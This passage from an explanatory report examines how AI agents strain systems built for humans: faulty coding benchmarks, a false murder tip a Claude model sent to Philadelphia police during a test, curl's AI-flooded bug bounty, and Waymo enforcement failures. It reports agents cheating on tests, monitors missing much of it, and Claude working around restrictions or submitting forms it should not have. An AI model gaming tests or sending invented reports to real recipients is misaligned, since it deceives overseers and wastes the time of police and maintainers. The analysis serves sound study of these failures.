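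Correct programs that fail the test help separate these explanations. When an agent writes a working annotation reader but fails because it named its helper function differently, the fault lies entirely in the test, since better conduct wouldn't change the result. In Vaid's experiments, every model faced a faulty test under the same ban, yet some reported it while others worked around it. The test can't explain that difference, so it must come from the agents.

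Faulty tests that reject correct programs also give agents a reason to cheat, because under ordinary scoring an agent that reports a faulty test gets no credit and ranks below one that writes whatever the test requires. A developer who trained agents on tasks like those in SWE-Bench Pro, about 30% of which are broken, would often reward the behaviour that ImpossibleBench counts as a violation. The option to stop and alert a human probably helped because it gave agents an accepted alternative to passing the test.

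In individual cases, it can be hard to tell whether an agent cheated or made a mistake. Zhong and colleagues describe a problem in which Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated option names in database software. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority when both the old and new names were present. The agent followed the test and said this was for backward compatibility, so that older programs would keep working. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A second AI model, assigned to look for cheating, accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench problems.

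### Hiding the tests

Agents can't easily tailor a program to tests they have never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but scores on the original, solvable problems fell too. Visible tests give honest agents useful information, including details that the description leaves out. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored scores on the original problems and stopped agents from passing by editing the tests, though other ways to cheat remained.

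SWE-bench Verified hid its tests from agents, so a correct solution could fail because it didn't use a function name that the tests expected but the task description never stated. Hidden tests are fair only if the description includes everything they check, or if an agent can reasonably infer it from the existing code.

Answers can leak in other ways. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, The Decoder reports. To prevent such copying, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation, which uses an older benchmark, deletes all changes made after the original bug report and blocks network access. Neither precaution stops a model from using solutions it memorised in training.

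If hidden tests supply the reward in training, an agent can still learn their weaknesses by trial and error. Poker researchers who couldn't see a program's code worked out where it rounded bets in the same way. Hidden tests are safer for a final evaluation because the agent cannot learn from the result.

*SpecBench* grades programs with visible tests, which check each feature separately, and hidden tests, which combine those features as a real user might. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but honest mistakes would also widen it, since a program can handle each feature correctly and still fail when a user combines them.

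### Testing properties instead of examples

A *property-based test* checks that a property that should hold for every input does hold on many randomly generated ones. A sorting function needs two properties: the output is in ascending order, and it contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The test must check both, because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the first, and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second.

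Such a test would catch both wrong sorting programs almost immediately. Ten different numbers can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and a single pass of swapping neighbours sorts only 512 of them, or about one in 7,000. The program with three stored answers does even worse, since it succeeds only if the list is already sorted. Neither program's author could prepare for the inputs, because nobody chooses them in advance.

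Property-based testing works less well when nobody can state the right property. A sorted list is easy to define, but a feature request such as "show type annotations in the diagram" has no such definition and may allow several reasonable results. A property-based test also has to call the function, so it can still reject a correct program over an unstated name or format. And a test writer can leave out a necessary property as easily as a necessary example.

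### Would a maintainer merge it?

Another remedy is to ask a project's maintainers whether they would merge the change into the project's official code. METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems without telling them who had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were merely poorly written.

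The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human solutions, although the projects had merged all of them. Human reviewers evidently wrongly reject some solutions too, or at least disagree about what is good enough. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after criticism.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, turned this standard into a benchmark in June 2026. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Every task has a list of requirements, some of which are blocking, and a solution that fails any blocking requirement scores zero. The grading addresses several of the faults found in older benchmarks:

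- A language model can adapt the tests to a solution's choice of names, so a differently named helper function doesn't cause a failure.
- Tests written by the agent have to fail on the original, faulty code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- Limits on the size and location of a change catch unnecessary edits.

The maintainers also run a small stress test of their own grading. Each one writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tries to get it accepted, then writes a valid but unusual one and checks that it passes. This tests for both false acceptances and false rejections. Lu and colleagues report a false acceptance rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

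Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, covers 55% more projects than the previous version and has 43% more blocking requirements. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, an agent that fixes a bug in one place must fix the same bug in a related part of the code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because reviewers often found subtle faults in the original changes, one of which contained a security flaw.

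Grading by this standard changes what counts as a correct program. In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to send all warning messages through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, but the solution failed a blocking requirement to send the whole message through the function. OpenAI's audits might count this as a false rejection, since the program works and the description doesn't specify how to handle long warnings. The maintainer set the requirement because a later change to the function would otherwise affect only part of the message. That concern is sensible for code that people will maintain for years, but less relevant to a user who just needs the program to run today.

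Outsiders have little way to check the benchmark, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* entry rates the benchmark's previous version "Not enough info". The grading also relies partly on language models, which can make mistakes, as one did when it accepted the backward-compatibility explanation.

The method also takes a lot of maintainers' time. At 40 hours each, the first version's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours. That is practical for a benchmark, but training can use far more problems, so developers will probably continue to rely on automated tests for much of the reward.

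## Public web forms and report queues built for human senders

A test suite can run the code it checks, but a police tip form or a software project's queue for security reports only collects text from strangers, and staff must find out whether it is true. This works as long as worthless messages are rare. They are fairly rare among human senders because writing takes time and most people have no reason to send one. With language models, messages take less time to write and more senders have a reason to send them.

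### A false tip about a real murder

Philadelphia's police department collects tips about open homicide cases through a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the site's form during an automated test, falsely claiming that it might have information about a murder listed there. The test required Claude to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

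The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives most of the dates:

- 18 July: Claude sends the tip. It ends up marked as spam and never reaches the Real-Time Crime Center, where the police vet tips.
- 28 September: Anthropic discovers what happened, shuts down the automated test and adds a validation step for future tests.
- 7 October: Anthropic tells the police, who knew nothing about it and then find the tip in the website's records.
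- 8 October: the two sides meet.
- 9 October: Anthropic publishes a report on this and other incidents.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The delay was 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about the incident for the first 72, so faster notification would have saved nine days at most. The tip was hard to notice because nothing had visibly gone wrong on either side: the form had accepted a message, as it does every day, and the test had produced a completed task.

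The police found no sign that anyone had breached their systems or data. They said their safeguards had limited the impact, but that it was no less serious for an AI system to present invented information as if it came from a person who knew about a homicide.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places such cases in a category of sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should not have. The report's other categories cover cases where Claude exploited a software flaw or got around restrictions on data and tools. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact", but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Until then, its agents can practise on replicas of websites,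 where submitted forms don't reach a real recipient.

### What the instructions left open

When an agent is told to invent a task for a web page and perform it, and the page is a form, the obvious task is to fill it in and send it. This is harmless on a page that converts miles to kilometres, but the instruction relied on the agent to recognize that a murder tip page is different. A person given the same assignment there would probably stop before the last click or choose another task, such as finding the date of a case.

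According to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated their targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. But users give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic says it also relies on training and on classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's behaviour.

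Clearer instructions aren't always enough either. Fortune reports a separate incident in which Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Philadelphia tip fits that description poorly, since the press accounts mention no obstacle and Claude seems to have completed its task. A remedy aimed only at persistence might not have prevented the tip.

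### What the form depends on

Written as an assume-guarantee contract, the tip site's guarantee would be that a plausible tip reaches an investigator. The assumptions about senders would include at least these:

- The sender is a person.
- The sender has a reason to write, such as knowledge of the case, a wish to help or a grudge.
- Lying costs the sender something.

People send police false tips, so the third assumption has never held perfectly. But a liar has to spend time on each message and risks prosecution. Pennsylvania's criminal code makes it an offence to pretend to give police information about a crime when you know you have none. The second assumption also helps investigators, because they can ask why a person would write. A tip from a victim's neighbour means something different from one sent by a suspect's rival.

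None of this applied to Claude. It had no connection with the case and nothing to gain from misleading the police, so an investigator looking for a motive would have found none. It had reached the site through a random choice of web page. Writing the tip took almost no effort, and Claude can't be prosecuted. Anthropic can face consequences for what Claude does, including bad publicity, but only after somebody connects the tip with Anthropic, which took more than ten weeks.

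### Three places to prevent the tip

A better agent, test or form could have stopped the tip, but each would have taken a different amount of effort.

An agent that recognised the page as a police channel could have left the form unsent without losing anything of value. The test's designers could have blocked submissions to real sites, though this would have made the test less realistic. The form's owners could have required proof of identity, but that would have put off real witnesses, some of whom have good reason to fear the people they are reporting. Most of the fault therefore lies with the agent and the company that ran it on live pages. This differs from the coding tests that rejected a correct program over an unstated function name, because the agent could not have prevented that failure by behaving better.

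The form still gave investigators no way to tell a machine's message from a witness's, so its safety depended on every agent that could reach it behaving well. A developer can correct its own agents, but it can't correct other developers' agents, which can also reach the site.

### Did the spam filter work?

The spam mark kept a false tip from reaching detectives, and the police credit their safeguards. But neither Fortune nor The Straits Times explains what triggered the mark, or whether software or a person applied it. The trigger may have been something incidental, such as an odd email address, and a future agent could easily send a tip without it.

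A single catch is weak evidence that the filter works, because by the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt rules out only catch rates below 5%. There is also a selection problem, since the police learned about this tip because Anthropic told them. If another agent's tip had passed the filter, an investigator might have spent a day on it, found nothing and filed it as another dead end.

A filter's catch rate also has to be weighed against the useful messages it removes. A filter that marked every message as spam would have stopped Claude's tip, but also every tip from a witness. Suppose a tip site receives 200 messages a month, 20 of them from people who know something. Its filter removes 95% of the worthless messages and, by mistake, 10% of the useful ones, so investigators read 27 messages, 18 of them useful. If agents send another 1,000 plausible messages and the filter catches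 half, investigators have to read 527 messages to find the same 18 useful ones. They can make the filter stricter, but it will then discard more tips from witnesses.

No such flood reached Philadelphia. Software projects, however, have been dealing with one for several years.

### The rise and end of curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and billions of phones, cars and other devices contain it. A small team led by the Swedish programmer Daniel Stenberg maintains it. In 2019 the project started a *bug bounty*, which pays strangers for reporting security flaws. Reports arrived through HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes.

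In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg (2024) counted 415 reports up to that point. The team had confirmed 64 as security flaws, 77 described ordinary bugs, and the other 66% were neither. Most reports were therefore worthless even before AI played much of a part, but the team could usually dismiss them quickly because they tended to look bad.

Stenberg described two false security reports sent to curl. One arrived in the autumn of 2023, when curl had announced a serious flaw but not yet published the details. The sender claimed to have found the secret fix online, but Google's chatbot Bard had assembled the supposed fix from pieces of older flaws. The other report described a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. It was polite and well organised, but wrong. When Stenberg asked for specifics, he received confident answers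 that made no sense. He eventually concluded that he was probably talking to an AI and closed the report. Good writing was no longer a sign that a sender had studied the code.

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by July 2025, about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop" and only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for at least half an hour. At three people and half an hour each, a report takes 1.5 hours of work. The team therefore spends 10 hours for each real flaw when 15% of reports are valid, roughly the rate in earlier years, and 30 hours when 5% are valid.

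The sender's side of the calculation explains why the reports kept coming. A sender gains on average

pR − c

where p is the chance that the report earns a reward, R is the reward and c is the cost of writing the report. curl paid a little over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities in all, or about $1,150 each. Suppose an invented report has a 1% chance of happening to be right. It then earns $11.50 on average, which is poor pay for an afternoon's work but good pay for one minute with a chatbot. Much of the cost falls on curl's team.

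The team first tried to discourage such reports. From May 2025 it required senders to state whether they had used AI, and it banned anyone who submitted slop. The reports continued, and Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the project would stop paying for reports of flaws from 31 January, though it still wanted to receive them.

### The reports became true

The project moved its reports to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but found it less suitable and returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. By April the slop had nearly disappeared, but Stenberg was receiving more reports than before. Most were made with AI, and many were very good. He wrote that he was spending hours a day on them.

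The end of the rewards can't be the whole explanation, since it gave nobody a reason to send more good reports. Better models probably matter more. In the autumn of 2025, a researcher named Joshua Rogers had already used AI tools to search curl's code and sent the team a list of problems that led to dozens of fixes. The Linux kernel's security list, which pays no rewards, went through the same change. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle its reports, wrote in a comment on the news site LWN that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Slop then raised that to about ten a week, and in early 2026 the list was receiving between five and ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the list had to bring in more maintainers.

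Even good reports can become a burden when many arrive at once, because somebody has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write or review a fix, and release it. A true report may well take more time than an invented one, which a maintainer can close and forget.

In November 2026 the news site Clubic reported, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has presumably doubled too.

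Fixes have not kept pace with reports of flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. Some of the others may be recent, and some may have been fixed without the ledger being updated, but a gap that large suggests that finding flaws has become much easier than repairing them.

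### Thirty reports a day

Suppose a project receives 10 reports a day and can review 12. Reports don't arrive evenly, so a short queue forms on busy days and disappears on quiet ones. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from arrival to the end of the review is

1 / (μ − λ) days

where λ is the number of arrivals a day and μ is the number of reports the team can review. Here that is 1/(12 − 10), or half a day. If arrivals rise by 15%, to 11.5 a day, the average becomes two days, four times as long. A team can therefore look comfortable until shortly before it fails.

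If arrivals then rise to 30 a day, the formula no longer applies, because the queue never settles. The backlog grows by 18 reports a day:

- After 10 days, 180 reports are waiting, which is 15 days of work.
- After 30 days, 540 reports are waiting, which is 45 days of work.
- If arrivals fall back to 10 a day at that point, the team has only two spare reviews a day, so it needs 270 days to catch up.

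One month of overload thus takes nine months to clear, even if every report is true and no sender has done anything wrong. If the team handles reports in order of arrival, a report of a dangerous flaw that arrived on day 30 would go unread for about six weeks. During that time, an attacker with a similar model might find the flaw independently.

Sorting the queue by danger helps a lot if the team does it well. At the 1.4% rate, attackers would eventually exploit about three of the 210 flaws reported each week. A team that can review 84 reports a week could easily handle those three if it knew which they were. If it picked reports at random, it would have only a 40% chance of reaching each of those three in time.

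### Whom the remedies shut out

Each common remedy restores one of the lost assumptions about senders but also turns away some people the channel was meant to serve.

**Identity checks** make it more likely that a sender is a person and make lying riskier. They suit a tax office, which needs to know who is writing anyway, but they would exclude frightened witnesses from a murder tip site, and those witnesses may be the only people with useful information. CAPTCHAs preserve anonymity, but capable agents can solve many of them, and people with poor eyesight often can't. Identity checks would have done little for curl, where real people with accounts were submitting reports written by a chatbot.

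**Deposits** address the cost of lying directly. If a sender loses a deposit D whenever a report is worthless, the average gain becomes

pR − c − (1 − p)D

If the reward is $1,150, a report has a 1% chance of success and writing it costs nothing, a deposit of about $12 removes the expected profit. A skilled researcher who is right half the time would lose only $6 per report on average, against $575 in expected rewards. But when there is no reward, as is now the case at curl, everyone who might be wrong expects to lose money, including volunteers who want to help. A deposit also excludes people without a suitable bank card, and it would be unsuitable for murder witnesses. Stenberg considered a refundable fee in 2025 and thought it rather hostile for an open project, and there was no system in place to collect it.

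**Agent labels** are disclosures by the sender that a machine wrote the message, and they leave the channel open. curl asked for such a label with its question about AI use, but the question depended on honest answers from the people it was meant to catch. A label works better if the developer builds it into the agent, so that every form the agent submits carries it. With a built-in label, the Philadelphia police could have identified Claude's tip on the day it arrived, and Anthropic could have searched for such submissions itself. But developers who want to deceive won't use labels. And if staff discard every labeled message, they will lose true reports from people who used AI because they write the language badly.

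**Automated triage** has a program read each report first. It works best when the program can check the claim. A report about curl, for example, can include a short demonstration that crashes the software, and a machine can run it in seconds. If 20 of the 30 daily reports in the example fail this check, 10 are left and the team can cope. If only three fail, 27 are left and the backlog still grows by 15 a day, so triage helps with false reports but does little about true ones. It also penalises researchers who have found a real flaw but can't demonstrate it on demand, which is common with errors that depend on exact timing. A murder tip contains nothing to run, so a program can judge only whether it sounds plausible, and language models are good at writing plausible tips.

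When a project receives too many valid reports, the most useful change is to move some of the work back to the sender. The project can ask for a tested fix with each report, which is a small request of a company whose model found the flaw and can usually draft the repair. Maintainers still have to review each fix, so their capacity might rise from 12 reports a day to, say, 20, which would still be too low if 30 arrived. The requirement would also turn away ordinary users who notice a problem but can't program, unless the project applies it only to bulk senders.

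## Traffic enforcement and emergency procedures meeting robotaxis

A police officer at a junction has to deal with every car that arrives. Officers and firefighters control traffic by pulling drivers over, fining them, holding up a hand or setting out cones. These methods work because drivers understand the signals, dislike the penalties and remember both the next time.

A *robotaxi* is a taxi without a human driver. The largest fleet discussed in this section belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, and has 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The cars' software combines learned parts with written rules. Most of the cars run nearly the same version, so the fleet behaves much like thousands of copies of one driver.

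### A ticket with nobody to receive it

Early one Saturday in September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, were checking for drunk drivers when a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The television station KTNV reports that the car pulled over and connected the officers to a Waymo employee. The officers didn't write a ticket because, as the department said in a post quoted by Newsday, their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'".

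The U-turn was the car's mistake, but the traffic stop went well. The procedure failed when it was time to write a ticket, because a ticket for bad driving has to name a driver and the robotaxi didn't have one.

California's legislature had passed a remedy, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, but it had not yet taken effect. Under the law, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), an officer who sees a violation leaves a "notice of noncompliance" in the car with the registration papers. The company then has 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous, to send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The overview gives the starting date as 1 January 2026, but KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets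 on California streets* reports that the DMV's date was 1 July.

A notice carries no set penalty, but repeated or severe violations can lead to restrictions or the loss of a permit. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV learns of a violation from the company that committed it. The Assembly's staff could not see how police would check that the DMV had received the notice.

It is unclear how much difference the notices have made. The DMV's most drastic step since July was to ban Waymo from California's freeways in November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* attributes the ban to particular incidents and doesn't mention notices.

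### What a fine means to a fleet

Cities can issue parking tickets to driverless cars because the car's owner pays them. According to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026), San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, totaling $957,008. The rate rose from 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026.

Waymo also had more cars and more passengers by then, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the fines had no effect. The ticket locations are more informative. *Waymo无人车18个月在旧金山吃了8300多张违停罚单* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, lists 577 tickets at one address near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at another nearby, and 288 along a stretch of Drumm Street. Together, these three places account for 15% of the total. A human driver would probably start avoiding an address after two or three tickets there.

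In theory, a fine deters a driver if

qF > B

where q is the chance that an offence leads to a ticket, F is the fine and B is what the driver gains by offending. A human driver also remembers where the ticket came from. A robotaxi learns nothing from the paper on its windshield, and Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that one drove around San Francisco with a parking ticket still attached.

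Only the company can respond, and it faces a different calculation. Changing the cars' behaviour saves money if

NkqF > C

where N is the number of cars, k is the number of offences per car each year, and C is the yearly cost of avoiding them. The fines grow with the fleet, while a software change costs about the same for ten cars as for ten thousand. A large fleet should therefore be easier to deter than a single driver, as long as programming is the main cost.

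Parking fines are probably not the main cost Waymo faces in deciding where its cars stop. The worst spots for illegal stopping are crowded and have very little legal kerb space, so a car that obeyed the rules would have to stop farther away, and some passengers might choose another taxi. Waymo's fines total about $2,400 a day, or roughly $2 for each of the more than 1,200 cars it runs in the Bay Area. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher, considers this meaningless to a company of Waymo's size. Waymo says it pays its tickets like any other driver and is working with the city's transport agency to improve.

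Waymo's cars do park illegally, but parking fines are poorly suited to deterring the company. The average fine of $115 takes a painful share of a taxi driver's daily earnings, while Waymo can treat it as a routine business expense. A fine that rose with each repeat violation at the same address would better fit the decision the company faces, which is whether to let its cars keep stopping there.

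### Passing stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped. Austin's school district records violations with cameras on its buses, and by late November 2025 it had documented 19 by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

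Waymo explained the cause in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, which include buses. The design had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

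The rule about priority vehicles was sensible, and so, presumably, was the attempt to improve the predictions. But the rule had only ever operated with the old predictions, and it worked badly with the new ones Waymo introduced.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Between 25 September and 14 November, police or schools issued 12 citations that Waymo traced to this fault. A person with 12 citations for passing school buses in seven weeks would probably lose their licence. Every car had the same fault, but no single car's record would have looked alarming, because the citations were spread over a fleet of 3,067 cars. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, by NHTSA's figure, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need a century to cover that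 distance.

### One update for 3,067 cars

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The best argument for treating a fleet as one driver is that no system of fines could change the habits of that many human drivers in 12 days. Fast installation had also let the fault spread through the fleet in September.

The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so, and it had not. In December, Waymo issued a software recall, which means it formally reported a defect and its remedy but did not need to bring the cars in. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its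 correction sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools.

At least five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo said it had issued an update, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, though some of those cars may not yet have received it. The district reported another violation on 1 December, two in January and one on 25 March.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the correction was adequate. The agency had found that most of the incidents it knew of occurred after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is not public. But if NHTSA's count includes Waymo's 12 citations, at least 13 incidents must have occurred after the update.

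The update may still have helped. The faulty software was on the road for about nine weeks, while the later incidents may come from most of a school year, so the weekly rate could have fallen even if the total rose. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. But the update did not end the problem, and one of the later cases had a different cause.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers approached a bus that was loading children in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what happened from video:

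1. The Waymo car is the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other cars pass the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car sends a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passes.
5. The assistant, in Michigan, answers "No".
6. The Waymo car drives past the bus, and the car behind it follows.

The software had stopped correctly, but a person told it to go. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger cars, so the flashing lights and stop arms failed to stop human drivers too. Waymo's procedure was at fault in this case because it let a single wrong answer override a correct stop, whereas the cars' software was at fault in the autumn cases. The district's cameras recorded the violations both times, but the Waymo cars had no driver who could learn from the citations.

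### An officer's raised hand

An officer who holds up a hand expects a driver to stop and wait until the officer signals again. If a lorry passes between them, the driver still knows the officer is behind it.

In one case, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at a junction, something temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. As with the school buses, the difficulty was in staying stopped. Unlike a stop sign, which requires a car to stop only once, a raised hand or a bus's stop arm stays in force after the car has stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it announced a recall.

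Another police procedure is the traffic break, in which patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes of a freeway to hold back the traffic behind them. This gives workers time to remove debris or clear a crash farther ahead. Few drivers learn about traffic breaks before encountering one. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan writes about never having heard of them before moving to California, but slowing down on first seeing one because drivers clearly shouldn't pass a police car that is swerving with its lights on.

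In early November 2026, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back. This way of holding back traffic has worked for years on drivers who didn't recognize it, so the car was at fault. Police can reasonably expect drivers, but not every piece of software, to guess what they want.

### Cones and closed lanes

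Traffic cones also require interpretation. A row of cones across a lane closes the gaps between the cones and the area behind them. Software that treated cones only as obstacles could drive through any gap that was wide enough.

Waymo's cars have had repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes. In the spring of 2026 the company took them off freeways, and in June it filed a recall after more than a dozen had entered closed work zones. According to NHTSA, the software might let a car enter such a zone and continue at speed. Freeway rides resumed later in the year. Eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None of them involved a collision or an injury.

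In one of the November incidents, three Waymo cars entered the same closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. If three drivers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading the cones, and their errors were independent, all three would misread them only once in a billion times. Human errors aren't fully independent, since drivers follow each other, as one did past the bus in Austin. But cars that run the same software can make the same mistake in the same place without following each other. A road crew that expects an occasional stray car may not have planned for several in a row.

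On 11 November the DMV added a ban on freeway driving to Waymo's permit. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city, although the DMV has authority only in California. To return to freeways, it has to show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Banning a fleet from freeways is a much better penalty than a ticket, because the ban applies to the shared policy and removes the dangerous behaviour from every car at once. Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it had done to just two companies since 2018. New rules let it restrict how many cars a company runs, or where, when and in what weather they drive. The drawback of a freeway ban is that it also prevents all the trips that would have gone well.

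### Turning a hand signal into a message

San Francisco officials had complained about robotaxis well before these recalls. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority listed emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic for anywhere from minutes to hours. It believed the calls covered only a fraction of such stops, since most happened late at night and few people think to call 911 about a stationary car. That August, cars belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet, and two months later lost its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

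Members of the public found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would make a robotaxi stop and stay put, and in 2023 activists used this to immobilise cars. In this case, the car was the system with a fixed response that people exploited.

California's new rules adapt emergency procedures to robotaxis. Companies must staff a telephone line for emergency services and answer calls within 30 seconds, and they must give responders a way to talk to the company from beside the car. They must also support training, keep detailed instructions up to date, and give access to any manual controls. Police elsewhere already move the cars themselves. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* mentions an officer in Nashville who moved a Waymo that was blocking a junction.

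Robotaxis make extra work for emergency responders. A fire crew can wave any human driver aside with the same gesture, but to move an empty car it needs to know how that company's model works. Six companies have held California permits to test cars without a driver, and responders need a separate plan for each.

The biggest change is the *geofencing* order, an electronic message that closes an area to driverless cars. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that companies must direct their fleets to leave the area within two minutes of receiving one. An official describes the closed area once, in a form all the cars can use, instead of relying on every car to interpret the scene correctly.

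This should work well for a building fire, which stays in one place for hours. It suits a traffic break much less, because the patrol cars are moving and a car at 60 mph covers two miles in two minutes. It also doesn't help an officer who steps into a junction to hold back one car, so the cars still have to understand short, improvised commands from people.

### The December power cut

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut disabled many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Human drivers usually treat an intersection with dark lights as an all-way stop and take turns. Some hesitate or go out of turn, but traffic keeps moving because each driver decides alone.

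Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times. The company had about 1,200 cars in the Bay Area by the following September, so unless the fleet had shrunk, some must have stopped more than once. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the company clear its cars from the streets.

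Stopping at an unfamiliar junction or asking a remote assistant for advice is usually safe, but either can cause trouble when every car does it at once. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has ten assistants, and on a normal day each car needs one minute of help every five hours. About three assistants are busy on average, and all ten are rarely needed.

Now suppose the lights fail across the city and, under the same rule, each car asks for confirmation at every dark junction. Within a few minutes all 1,000 cars are waiting, and the same ten assistants can answer only ten of them a minute. Each car gets one answer every 100 minutes, drives to the next dark junction and rejoins the queue. Waymo's actual numbers were certainly different, but the length of that telephone call suggests its human assistants were badly overloaded.

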